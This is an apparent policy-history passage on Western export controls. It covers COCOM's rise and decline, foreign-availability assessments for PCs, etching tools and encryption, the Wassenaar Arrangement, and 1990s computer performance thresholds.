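The United States had been the only one of COCOM's 17 members to object to these sales, so the committee moved quickly. Its decision took effect on 15 August, four weeks after the announcement, according to Compute!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989). Some European governments had wanted to go much further. Lachica (1989) reported in *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* that the final order added laptops, which Commerce had left out in July at the Pentagon's insistence, and the more capable IBM PS/2 Model 50. The order cited exports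 from countries outside COCOM, including Taiwan, India, China and Brazil. Military versions of portable computers and certain graphics workstations stayed under control, and exporters had to ship complete systems to the Soviet bloc, not parts.

According to Physics Today (1989), Mosbacher argued that the change would strengthen the control system as well as help exporters, because it removed a restriction that many scientists and businesspeople considered futile. Some evidence supported this. Two years earlier, a US customs officer stationed abroad had told the National Academies panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs." In the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a later panel's computer experts concluded that trying to control inherently uncontrollable products wasted resources and undermined the credibility of export controls.

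### Plasma etching tools, 2014 to 2016

To make a chip, a factory repeatedly coats a silicon wafer with thin layers of material and cuts patterns into them. Plasma dry etching cuts these patterns with an electrically charged gas. "Anisotropic" etching cuts mainly in one direction, usually straight down, so the factory can place very small features close together.

On 16 July 2014, the trade association Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International (SEMI) told BIS that Chinese companies were making such tools in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality to make the American control ineffective. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) defines the controlled tools by two measures. They had to be designed or optimized to:

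- produce critical dimensions of 65 nanometres or less;
- keep variation across the wafer to 10 percent or less, measured at three standard deviations and leaving out no more than the outer 2 millimetres.

Chipmakers had begun mass production at 65 nanometres almost a decade earlier, so the control covered much more than the newest tools. BIS decided that SEMI's evidence was enough to start an assessment and gave the public 15 days to comment. It asked for the names of Chinese models and manufacturers, production and export figures, test results, and estimates of what the control was costing American companies.

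BIS staff then visited a company in China that made etching tools meeting the specification and a chip factory there that used a Chinese-made tool. On 4 February 2015, Under Secretary Eric Hirschhorn signed a finding of foreign availability in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015). This was less than seven months after SEMI's filing. BIS took about five months after accepting the claim, a month longer than Part 768 now allows.

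BIS had much better evidence than analysts had in most of the 1980s cases. Analysts assessing Soviet supplies often had to work from brochures and second-hand reports, whereas BIS could inspect a Chinese tool in the country where the buyers were. The Federal Register notice (2015) mentions meetings with other agencies but no dispute with Defense.

American toolmakers still did not get immediate decontrol, because the United States had committed itself to controlling everything on the common list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 41-country successor to COCOM. BIS sent the State Department a proposal to remove the etching tools from that list, and in the meantime offered partial relief. From 21 May 2015, a licence exception called CIV let exporters supply the tools and related software and technology to civilian buyers for civilian uses without applying for individual licences (Bureau of Industry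 and Security, 2015).

The other members agreed to delete the entry in December 2015. BIS removed it from the American list on 20 September 2016 and gave the foreign availability finding as the reason in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). Full decontrol took 26 months from SEMI's filing. After the deletion, these tools no longer needed the CIV exception, so its abolition for all products in BIS's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) did not affect them.

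### How etching tools came back under control

BIS's end-use controls of October 2022 required an American company to get a licence to supply an etching tool, or almost anything else covered by the EAR, if it knew the item would help make chips at a Chinese plant producing advanced ones. A year later, BIS put etching equipment back on the control list itself. A legal summary published by Mondaq includes equipment designed for dry etching among the additions to entry 3B001, from which BIS had deleted etching tools in 2016.

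The new controls are consistent with the 2015 finding, which BIS did not withdraw. That finding concerned tools capable of 65 nanometres, while BIS aimed the new controls at equipment for much more advanced chips. A Chinese tool that was an adequate substitute at 65 nanometres might be of little use for making those chips.

Several companies and trade groups warned that foreign suppliers would undercut the 2022 tool controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that national security required it to act before the other Wassenaar members had agreed to similar controls. When one commenter said that some less advanced tools were already widely available in China, BIS replied only that it gave priority to coordinating with other governments, but it invited further comments on changes in foreign availability.

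Because BIS controls the newly listed tools partly for national security reasons, SEMI could in principle file another claim under Part 768. But the kind of evidence that led to full decontrol in 2016 would now remove only the national security control, and the regional stability control would remain.

### Encryption: exempt from the test

Until 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption products as munitions, to which the foreign availability test did not apply. Encryption software should have been an easy case for the test, because anyone with the source code can copy it at almost no cost, and programmers outside the United States knew the main algorithms.

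In November 1996, President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. This would have exposed the controls to claims of foreign availability, so he exempted encryption from the test in the same order. He said that exports could harm national security even if comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not argue about foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified information. Commerce could still take foreign products into account, but nobody could force it to lift a control because of them.

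The first reason contradicts the premise of the test. Intelligence agencies might benefit if most people abroad used weak encryption, even though a determined adversary could easily find something stronger. A control could then serve its purpose just by influencing what ordinary buyers used. The second reason would make the government's position almost impossible to check.

Opponents of the controls gathered the evidence themselves. In 1999, researchers led by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms such as Triple DES. The count does not measure how many people used the products, but quantity matters less for software than for machine tools because one supplier can serve any number of buyers.

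In January 2000, the government allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most non-government buyers after a technical review. The surveys had helped industry make its case, but the controls also faced court challenges on free speech grounds and hard lobbying by American software companies. Washington Monthly credits Clinton with standing up to the Pentagon to loosen controls on computers, chips and encryption. The change was a political choice, and no official had to rule on whether the foreign products met the four criteria.

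### Was the procedure useless?

Foreign availability may have had more influence than the formal procedure's record suggests. The procedure led to decontrol in only two of the first nine cases, with long delays and little interest from industry, but the government often relaxed controls by other means, and foreign supply seems to have influenced those decisions too. Alongside its assessments, the Office of Foreign Availability had carried out 38 less formal reviews by July 1987 to inform the annual revision of the control list. COCOM decontrolled 16-bit microcomputers in October 1987 as part of a wider review of computers, while Commerce's own notice of foreign availability was still held up in Washington.

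*U.S. Easing On Exports Of Computers* reports that when the United States eased export controls on low-end mainframes in 1990, officials said European companies had already sold many similar models in the Eastern bloc. In 2023, BIS dropped a control on one type of metal-deposition tool after a commenter, without a formal assessment or a trip to China, pointed out that factories had used such tools for more than a decade to make older chips and that the tools were available outside the United States. BIS cited only the tools' long use in making older chips as its reason.

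Other cases support the reply less well, because the motive for relaxing the control had little to do with substitutes. The Bush administration proposed to COCOM that it free most off-the-shelf personal computers, along with some telecommunications equipment and machine tools. According to a White House statement in The American Presidency Project, these sectors were key to improving infrastructure in Eastern Europe. Tech Monitor reported that COCOM later halved its core list of civilian technologies, after a one-third cut the year before. By then the political reasons for the controls were disappearing. These decisions would probably have freed many products that no foreign competitor could match, and they are weak evidence of how the government treats a futile control on a country it still regards as a serious rival.

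The formal procedure was most useful when officials disagreed and somebody had to decide. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Office of Foreign Availability announced that Commerce would raise the limit for licence-free computers from 12.5 million to 67 million theoretical operations per second. The change did not automatically cover the countries that COCOM still restricted, but if the allies failed to agree within four months, US law required Washington to act alone, according to Tech Monitor. The less formal routes had no such deadline and worked only if the officials in charge were willing to relax the control. In 1989 the Pentagon was unwilling, but Mosbacher could still lift the control on AT-class computers because the law let him decide on the evidence of foreign supply.

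## Why did COCOM hold together, and why did it erode?

COCOM had no treaty and no power to punish anyone, yet its members kept it going for 44 years because they feared the Soviet Union, had little trade with it to lose and at first depended heavily on American money and technology. That dependence began to fade in the mid-1950s, and members pressed for shorter lists of controlled goods and more exemptions. Their fear of the Soviet Union lasted until about 1990, and COCOM closed soon afterwards.

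### An agreement without a treaty

COCOM began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Eight more, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the members probably never put their founding agreement in writing. None of them had a legal duty to attend meetings or follow decisions.

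Secrecy made membership easier. West German officials told OTA that COCOM would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because some governments, notably the French, would not acknowledge it in public. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) describes a staff of about 20 and weekly consultations in the basement of a US embassy annexe in Paris.

The members kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. They rarely argued about weapons or reactors. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which had three levels. Members agreed not to sell items on the top level without COCOM's permission. They could sell items on the middle level up to a fixed quantity. They could sell items on the lowest level in any quantity, as long as they reported the sale and monitored how the buyer used the items.

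A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government to request a one-time exception. Delegates considered these requests every week, and a single objection was enough to reject one. Changes to the lists also needed unanimity, so one member could keep an item on the list against the wishes of all the others, as the United States did with personal computers until 1989. One member could also block an addition. Geran and Weinrod (1983), in *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, wanted to change that rule so that COCOM could tighten its controls.

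Each government punished its own firms under its own laws. A government that disagreed with a COCOM refusal could declare a "national interest exception" and make the sale anyway, but a State Department official told OTA that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases out of COCOM. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, it went directly to the other governments at the highest level.

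### What held the members together

In 1949, the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of all trade between Western and Eastern Europe. An ally that lost its aid would have lost far more than it could earn by trading with the East. By 1955, aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and East-West trade had grown to about $2.5 billion.

The Battle Act of 1951 made explicit the threat to cut off American aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, though the president could continue aid if he found that ending it would harm American security. The United States never cut off any country's aid under the act. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether presidents had avoided confrontations. COCOM's exceptions helped presidents avoid them, because a president could cite COCOM's approval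 of a sale as a reason to continue aid to the exporting country.

American technology gave Washington leverage for longer. The United States was the preferred or only supplier of many computers, and a French firm that had bought a controlled American product needed a new US licence to resell it abroad. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the American economy was also so much stronger than those of the allies that the United States could afford the lost sales. The allies also had a military reason to cooperate. NATO had decided in 1952 to rely on better weapons instead of matching the Soviet bloc in numbers, so it needed to keep its technical lead.

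COCOM's members still found it useful in 1979, long after the aid had dwindled, so pressure alone does not explain their loyalty. Japan could cite the list when it wanted to refuse a Soviet or Chinese request for strategic goods. West German firms watched for competitors who broke the rules. The members also gave up little trade. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) puts trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, at no more than 10 percent of the members' total trade.

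### The end of the stricter China list

During the Korean War, COCOM's members set up a separate China Committee, which for a time embargoed more goods to China than COCOM did to the Soviet Union. The gap widened in 1954, when COCOM cut its own list from 265 items to 170.

Members then used exceptions to get around the China list. They proposed shipping $3 million worth of embargoed goods to China in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956 (Kalijarvi 1957, *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*). Kalijarvi warned that the issue could divide the United States from Britain and France. A paper in the CIA's files traces most of the pressure to commercial interests in Britain, Japan, France and West Germany. Several governments also objected in principle to treating China more harshly than the Soviet Union.

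In April 1957, more than 100 British members of parliament from both sides of the House backed a motion deploring the damage to exports, the British ambassador told the State Department (Caccia, in *Letter From the British Ambassador*). Washington was considering narrowing the gap by adding items to the Soviet list, but the British had already said that other member countries would not accept this.

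On 30 May, Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd told the House of Commons that Britain would in future apply the same lists to China and the Soviet bloc, and expected most other members to follow (Hansard, 1957). The separate China Committee stopped operating that year. The United States kept its total embargo on trade with China, but China could now buy many of the embargoed goods from US allies.

Britain openly stopped applying the China list while remaining in COCOM, and Washington could not make it resume. The list was also hard to defend because goods that Western firms were free to sell to the Soviet Union could presumably reach China from there.

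### More exceptions, many of them American

Exceptions to the Soviet list multiplied during détente, the easing of East-West tension in the late 1960s and 1970s. The value of the exceptions COCOM approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, far faster than inflation. Lind and Mastanduno write that exceptions ran into the thousands each year, but OTA's counts are lower, at 1,646 approvals in 1975 and about half as many in 1977.

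COCOM refused only 12 of 1,380 exception requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, yet American firms accounted for about half of all exceptions in the 1970s. Computers made up 63 percent of the value of approved exceptions in 1977, and American companies dominated that business. European officials thought it hypocritical for the strictest member to ask for the most exceptions.

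The high approval rate does not prove that the list had become meaningless, because firms may not have applied for sales that COCOM was certain to refuse, and exceptions for minor items may have made governments more willing to keep the list. But some approvals probably did harm. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the machines probably helped make Soviet missiles more accurate.

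Delays also caused resentment. COCOM's rules called for a decision within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension, but the United States regularly took longer. Some American officials did not know the deadlines existed. Foreign companies suspected that Washington was holding up their sales to help American competitors. Washington's decisions hurt American firms too. In 1978, President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision nine months later, but the contract eventually went to a French company.

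The trend towards looser controls could be reversed. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, COCOM members agreed not to propose any more exceptions for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted, according to Wallerstein and Snyder.

### The pipeline dispute, 1982

In 1962, the United States tried to stop its allies from selling wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. It acted through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in COCOM. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Washington could not stop Britain, Italy or Japan from selling similar pipe. According to OTA, the Soviet Union found other suppliers, expanded its own pipe production and finished the pipeline about a year late.

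Twenty years later, Western European companies had contracts to equip a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the ban kept General Electric from exporting patented rotors for compressors that European companies were to supply. France and West Germany said they would continue to equip the pipeline.

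In February 1982, the State Department opposed extending the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees, partly because Washington was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures (the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*, 1982). Reagan extended the ban to both groups in June (Reagan Library, 1982). The extension resembled today's foreign direct product rule in its reach over foreign factories.

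That August, the European Community (1982) called the extension "unlawful under international law". Britain and France used blocking statutes, laws that forbade companies on their territory to obey the American order. In Scotland, workers loaded pipeline equipment made by John Brown Engineering onto a Soviet freighter while Washington prepared to penalise the firm. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. In November, Reagan cancelled the pipeline sanctions, expecting the allies to make firm commitments on wider economic policy towards Moscow in return (Reagan Library).

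The dispute damaged COCOM even though the allies had never agreed to embargo this equipment through it and Reagan's stated aim was reconciliation in Poland. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, no other country afterwards agreed to follow the United States in carrying out intrusive checks on buyers of dual-use goods or requiring re-export licences. Allied governments also became suspicious of American motives and often failed to distinguish COCOM's aims from Washington's other foreign policy goals.

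### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, broke COCOM's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. The sale became a scandal in 1987.

Toshiba had at first turned the Soviet buyers down. Lind and Mastanduno report that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment in breach of the rules. The French government excused these sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above the limits, that détente had been in fashion and that COCOM did not work very well. If Toshiba believed that the Soviet Union would get such machines anyway, it would have seen obeying the rules as losing a sale without protecting anyone.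 Weak enforcement in one member country could therefore undermine compliance in another.

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. COCOM responded in January 1988 by tightening enforcement and shortening its list, according to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. Officials hoped this would dissuade Congress from imposing trade sanctions on the two companies.

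### Suppliers outside the committee

Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of COCOM to protect their neutrality, although both were important alternative sources of some products on its control list. They cooperated with COCOM informally and not very predictably. OTA thought neither would allow a sale that risked a serious confrontation with COCOM's members.

Western goods also reached the Soviet bloc illegally through neutral countries. Washington could pressure these countries because they wanted American technology. In late 1982, it held up approval for an American-built semiconductor plant in Austria, and the Austrian government agreed to tighten its controls, according to Geran and Weinrod.

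Such pressure was less useful against countries that could make adequate products without American help, and more of these countries emerged during the 1980s. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* proposed a "community of common controls" whose members would trade more freely with one another and apply the same controls to trade with the East. The community would in time include advanced and fast-industrialising countries outside COCOM. COCOM had not achieved this by 1989, when exports from non-members were among the US government's reasons for lifting export controls on personal computers.

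### The core list and the end of COCOM

In May 1990, the United States proposed large changes to the control lists and agreed to move towards a shorter "core list". European officials told a National Academies panel that they welcomed the proposal. They no longer considered a Warsaw Pact invasion of Western Europe plausible, and many, especially in Germany, saw the East as a future market. Most still wanted to control very advanced technology.

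After the deep cuts of the early 1990s, the members agreed on 16 November 1993 to close COCOM, and it shut on 31 March 1994. Lipson attributes the decision to worries about competitiveness, resentment of American dominance and a belief that the controls were slowing market reforms in former communist countries. Washington also wanted to help Russia convert its arms industry to civilian production. It is unclear who started the process. American officials pointed to talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded COCOM's end once the Soviet Union broke up.

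### Wassenaar: lists without a veto

COCOM's members and other countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996. The Arrangement kept COCOM's practice of agreeing on control lists but dropped the rule that had made them binding.

| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| Members | 17 US allies, including the United States, at the end | 33 at the start, including Russia |
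| Who decides on a sale | All members, each with a veto | The exporting country alone |
| After one member refuses | No other member should sell | Another member may sell, but should report it |

If Germany refuses to export a sensitive machine tool and Italy licenses an almost identical one within the next three years, Italy should tell Germany within 60 days, preferably within 30. Germany can then complain but cannot stop the sale.

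The negotiators could not agree on a common enemy. The United States at first wanted to go ahead without Russia, which refused to cancel existing arms contracts with Iran. European governments thought the new body could not work without Russia, and they prevailed. At the first plenary meeting, in April 1996, Russia insisted on reporting such sales only once they were complete, rather than when it issued the licence, but it gave way in July.

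Russia's membership has since become a larger problem. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists and used shared information to gather intelligence. Wolf and Weinstein note that the other members cannot expel Russia because changing the membership requires every member's consent, including Russia's. China is not a member, and the members have not agreed to treat it as a target.

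### Which explanations fit the dates?

Scholars and officials have blamed COCOM's decline on the loss of a common threat, allied firms' growing technical ability, commercial conflict, American unilateralism and weak enforcement. Each played some part, but they explain different stages of the decline.

The loss of the Soviet threat fits the end of COCOM well. The members made their deepest cuts to the controls after 1989 and closed COCOM less than three years after the Soviet Union broke up. A reduced threat explains the earlier episodes less well. Britain abandoned the China list only months after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, and the pipeline dispute came at a time of high East-West tension. But changes in how threatened the members felt do help explain why exceptions increased during détente and why members stopped requesting them for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan.

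Cupitt and Grillot (1997), in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, challenge the idea that cooperation declined with the threat. They found that all six kinds of cooperation they measured among the members increased between 1985–89 and 1990–94. They think the members had come to see themselves as a community of liberal states. Lipson also attributes the members' decision to replace COCOM rather than abandon it partly to shared norms.

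But governments can cooperate closely while denying the target less. If all 17 members agree to halve the control list and enforce the rest carefully, cooperation has improved, but the target can buy more than before. Cupitt and Grillot's finding is good evidence that a breakdown in cooperation did not cause COCOM's end, but it does not show that the controls were as strong in 1993 as in 1985.

As an explanation for COCOM's erosion, the technical rise of allied firms fits the 1980s best. By 1985, Congress had evidence, much of it anecdotal, that American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, partly because buyers were avoiding American parts to escape US re-export rules. The rise of allied firms came too late to explain the end of the China list, but the fall in American aid came early enough. European trade with the East overtook American aid in 1955, two years before Britain dropped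 the list. The fall in aid and the rise of allied firms both weakened Washington's ability to reward or punish its allies.

COCOM's controls were tighter in some years than in others because changes in fear and American leverage determined how far governments could act on their exporters' wishes. Commercial conflict alone cannot explain the variation, because it was present through almost the whole history. British exporters wanted the China trade in 1957, and French firms wanted Soviet orders in the 1970s.

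Allied controls were tightening soon after the pipeline dispute, which is evidence that American unilateralism did not destroy COCOM. Britain announced tighter controls in July 1983, Japan was taking steps to do the same, and the Reagan administration was putting money and staff into modernising COCOM's headquarters. COCOM outlived the dispute by more than 11 years. The dispute did more to limit what the allies would agree to in future, above all on re-export controls.

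Weak enforcement helps explain how the Soviet Union got equipment that COCOM's members had agreed to withhold, but it does not explain why COCOM closed. COCOM never had common penalties, and the Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal led its members to tighten enforcement.

The dates are consistent with the idea that as American leverage fell, the allies gradually became freer to act on commercial interests they had always had. Fear of the Soviet Union kept a core of controls in place until about 1990. After that, the members had little reason to keep a committee directed against the Soviet Union.

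### Did COCOM slow the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union lagged behind the West in electronics. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The scholar Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was probably an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Lind and Mastanduno cite both judgements but say the effect of controls is hard to separate from other causes of the lag.

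The gap also narrowed while COCOM was operating. Using documents from a Soviet source code-named Farewell, the Defense Department calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. This calculation is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate. The department was arguing for stricter controls at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise Soviet gains.

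The Soviet Union got much of its Western technology through espionage. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. By then, about 1,000 KGB agents worldwide were working on technology theft. A defender of COCOM could argue that this shows the controls worked, because a government does not need so many agents to get things it can buy openly. But some firms based in the United States and West Germany willingly helped build the Soviet Union's most advanced semiconductor plant.

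Soviet industry also made poor use of the Western technology it got. Planners rewarded factory managers for meeting quotas, and installing a new process could make them miss their quota. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to say which way to turn it, how many times and with how many hands. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than COCOM did.

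The lag is therefore weak evidence that COCOM worked, since the Soviet Union might have fallen behind even with free access to Western goods. In 1979, officials in West Germany, France and Japan told OTA that ending COCOM would make only a small difference. Their governments would still restrict military technology, and the Soviet Union had too few suitable exports to pay for many more imports. COCOM probably did delay some Soviet programmes and make them more expensive. A country that was better at copying and spreading new technology would have gained more from each leak.

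### Conditions for coordination

Lind and Mastanduno emphasise four conditions that made coordination easier during the Cold War: concentrated supply, a shared sense of threat, little trade with the target and a permanent institution. The episodes above support all four and suggest three more. COCOM is one case, so it cannot show which conditions are necessary, but anyone assessing another control can check for each one separately.

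1. Cooperating governments control all adequate sources. List every firm that makes the product, along with the makers of any parts it cannot replace, and see whether any are beyond the group's reach. The United States and Japan could run a separate arrangement for supercomputers because they were the main makers.
2. Each supplier's government considers the target a threat to its own country. A good sign is that it has refused profitable sales without American pressure.
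3. Suppliers have little to lose. Compare the target's share of each supplier's trade with the 10 percent ceiling in COCOM's case, and check whether the target could retaliate by withholding something the supplier needs.
4. The leading country can offer or withhold more than the forgone sales are worth. American aid to Western Europe met this test in 1949 and failed it by 1955.
5. All suppliers accept the military case for the list, and the leading country follows it too. A rapid rise in exceptions, like the one for China between 1954 and 1956, is a warning that they do not.
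6. The suppliers decide together, and one member's refusal binds the rest. Check whether another member may lawfully make the sale, as it may under Wassenaar.
7. Every government catches and punishes its own violators. Look for prosecutions, and for penalties larger than the profit from an illegal sale.

COCOM survived for decades even though enforcement was uneven and the United States came to have much less leverage than it had at the start, so weak enforcement and reduced leverage do not necessarily end a control regime. But COCOM lasted less than five years after its members stopped expecting a Soviet attack.

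## Why were the computer controls of the 1990s relaxed?

Between 1991 and 2002, the United States raised almost a thousandfold the speed above which it closely controlled computer sales to countries such as China. It did so mainly because ordinary American computers kept exceeding the limit, and manufacturers sold so many of them, through so many dealers, that officials could not keep track. By 1999, buyers could also link unrestricted machines into clusters faster than any single computer they could import without a licence. Foreign competition played only a small part.

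### How officials rated a computer

In June 1990, COCOM adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula first rated each processor:

rating = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length / 96)

A processor that performed 300 million operations a second on 64-bit numbers had a rating of 300 MTOPS. At the same speed on 32-bit numbers, its rating was 200. TPP, the measure for today's AI chips, also adjusts for word length, which it calls bit length, but it would halve the rating for 32-bit numbers. For a computer with several processors, the exporter combined the individual MTOPS ratings.

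CTP was easy to administer because an exporter could calculate it from the hardware specifications without running any software, but it was a rough guide to a computer's usefulness. According to GAO, a group of officials, manufacturers and academics found in December 1997 that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

### The arrangement with Japan

The supercomputers of the early 1980s were easy to control. They cost tens of millions of dollars, needed special cooling and power supplies, and depended on the manufacturer's staff to install and service them. Almost all of them came from the United States until Japanese companies began to compete. In 1984, the American and Japanese governments agreed to regulate exports jointly.

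*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, is the main source for the history of this arrangement. For seven years, the governments coordinated sales of about ten named models, the fastest on the market. A buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who could use the machine, or software that recorded its activity. India's weather bureau received an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 on terms that barred other Indian scientists from using it.

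The arrangement seems to have worked well while two countries made nearly all the machines. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a country of concern had secretly obtained a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. Manufacturers disliked the arrangement, partly because the governments did not publish its terms. American companies suspected that the Japanese government was treating their Japanese competitors more leniently.

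By late 1990, several European companies seemed ready to enter the market, and the arrangement did not bind them. Technology was also changing too fast for a list of named models. In 1991, the two governments replaced the list with a general definition of a supercomputer as any machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more. They also gave each other 30 days to review licence applications.

The new definition was soon outdated. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee complained that the company's workstations now exceeded the supercomputer limit. That September, the administration proposed raising the limit to 2,000 MTOPS. It agreed with Japan on 1,500 MTOPS, and the new limit took effect in February 1994.

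### When is a threshold defensible?

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a method that anyone could check and repeat. They argued that controls on fast computers make sense only if three things are true:

1. Some important military tasks need a fast computer and are impossible, or much harder, without one.
2. Some hostile countries have the scientific and military skills to carry out those tasks.
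3. Governments can actually keep the computers from those countries.

A sensible threshold therefore has to fall between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance a hostile country can get despite the controls, either from its own industry or by buying machines that nobody can track. Setting the threshold any lower burdens exporters without denying computing power to anyone. The upper bound is the performance at which the next group of important military tasks becomes possible, and a threshold above it allows the export of capabilities that the government could still withhold.

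Suppose hostile countries can easily get computers rated at 4,000 MTOPS, and the least demanding military task they can't yet perform needs 7,000. A threshold of 3,000 would be futile because it would restrict computers they can already get, while one of 9,000 would let them buy computers capable of the task. Any threshold between 4,000 and 7,000 is defensible. A government that cares about its exporters would choose one near 7,000, because a lower threshold would block sales without protecting any additional task.

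### Estimating the lower bound

The Stanford team treated controllability as a matter of degree and looked at six features of a computer besides its speed:

- its size, since small machines are easy to move and need no special building;
- its age, since makers lose track of machines that owners resell;
- how easily the owner can add processors;
- how many the maker has sold, with companies putting the limit for tracking anywhere from about 200 to several thousand;
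- whether the maker sells directly or through dealers;
- the price of the cheapest version, since many university and corporate departments could spend up to about half a million dollars.

On these criteria, the most powerful uncontrollable machines in 1995 were multiprocessor computers such as Silicon Graphics' Challenge series. In March 1994, a related model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of 18. A buyer could import a small version below the threshold, switch it off, add processor boards and restart it as a supercomputer without the maker knowing.

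The team assumed that such a model became uncontrollable two years after it went on sale, once a second-hand market had developed. That put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and above 16,000 by the end of the decade. If machines instead became uncontrollable after only one year, a threshold of 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would already be largely obsolete in 1996.

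Western machines that could not be controlled set the lower bound, because they were faster than computers made in Russia, China and India. All three countries had turned to linking many processors together because their own industries could not make fast ones, and they increasingly used imported chips. India's Param 8600 of 1992, the first supercomputer from a developing country, used an American processor and a British one. Builders in these countries could therefore keep improving their computers as Western chips improved, but they got technical information about new chips later than Western companies did.

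### Estimating the upper bound

To find the upper bound, the team asked engineers for the smallest computer on which they could still do useful work. The question was awkward because engineers always wanted a faster machine. Their answers often depended on how soon they needed results. A code-breaking program might be worthless if it took more than 24 hours, while aircraft designers worked best with results the next morning.

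The team had only three months to review about 700 American defence applications, so it interviewed the people behind only a small fraction of them. Most research and design work needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and the controls could no longer prevent it. Even the F-22 fighter's designers could have managed without a supercomputer. Computers that anyone could buy were also enough for designing a first nuclear weapon and for much code-breaking.

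Above the lower bound, one group of applications needed at least around 7,000 MTOPS, including acoustic sensors for submarine warfare and the processing of radar images. Another group, which included military weather forecasting and surveillance by drones, needed at least around 10,000. Many of these applications had to run in real time on a ship or aircraft, with little space or electrical power. The team concluded that raising the threshold from 4,000 to 7,000 would give up very little of military value.

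These estimates were based on American practice. Russian or Chinese scientists with poor hardware might have written more efficient programs, in which case the true upper bound was lower. The team also had little evidence on which countries could use fast computers for which purposes, because the US government did not collect it systematically.

### How the gap closes

The lower bound rises whenever manufacturers release a faster mass-market machine, and the computing power needed for a fixed task tends to fall as programmers find better methods. Eventually the lower bound exceeds what each task needs, and hardware controls can no longer prevent that task. A gap between military needs and the power of uncontrollable machines lasts only if new, more demanding military tasks keep appearing.

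Budgets can close the gap even when such tasks are technically possible. If military engineers choose a group of cheap computers over one expensive supercomputer, an adversary can do the same work. The gap also closes if the fastest computers stop pulling ahead of those that export controls can't restrict. Goodman and colleagues thought this could happen if the industry stopped building special machines and instead combined ordinary parts into powerful systems.

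The case for the controls had weakened by the time of a 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer still considered the controls viable, but they found it increasingly hard to identify extremely important applications that a hostile country could carry out and that depended on computers governments could still control.

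### From 195 to 190,000

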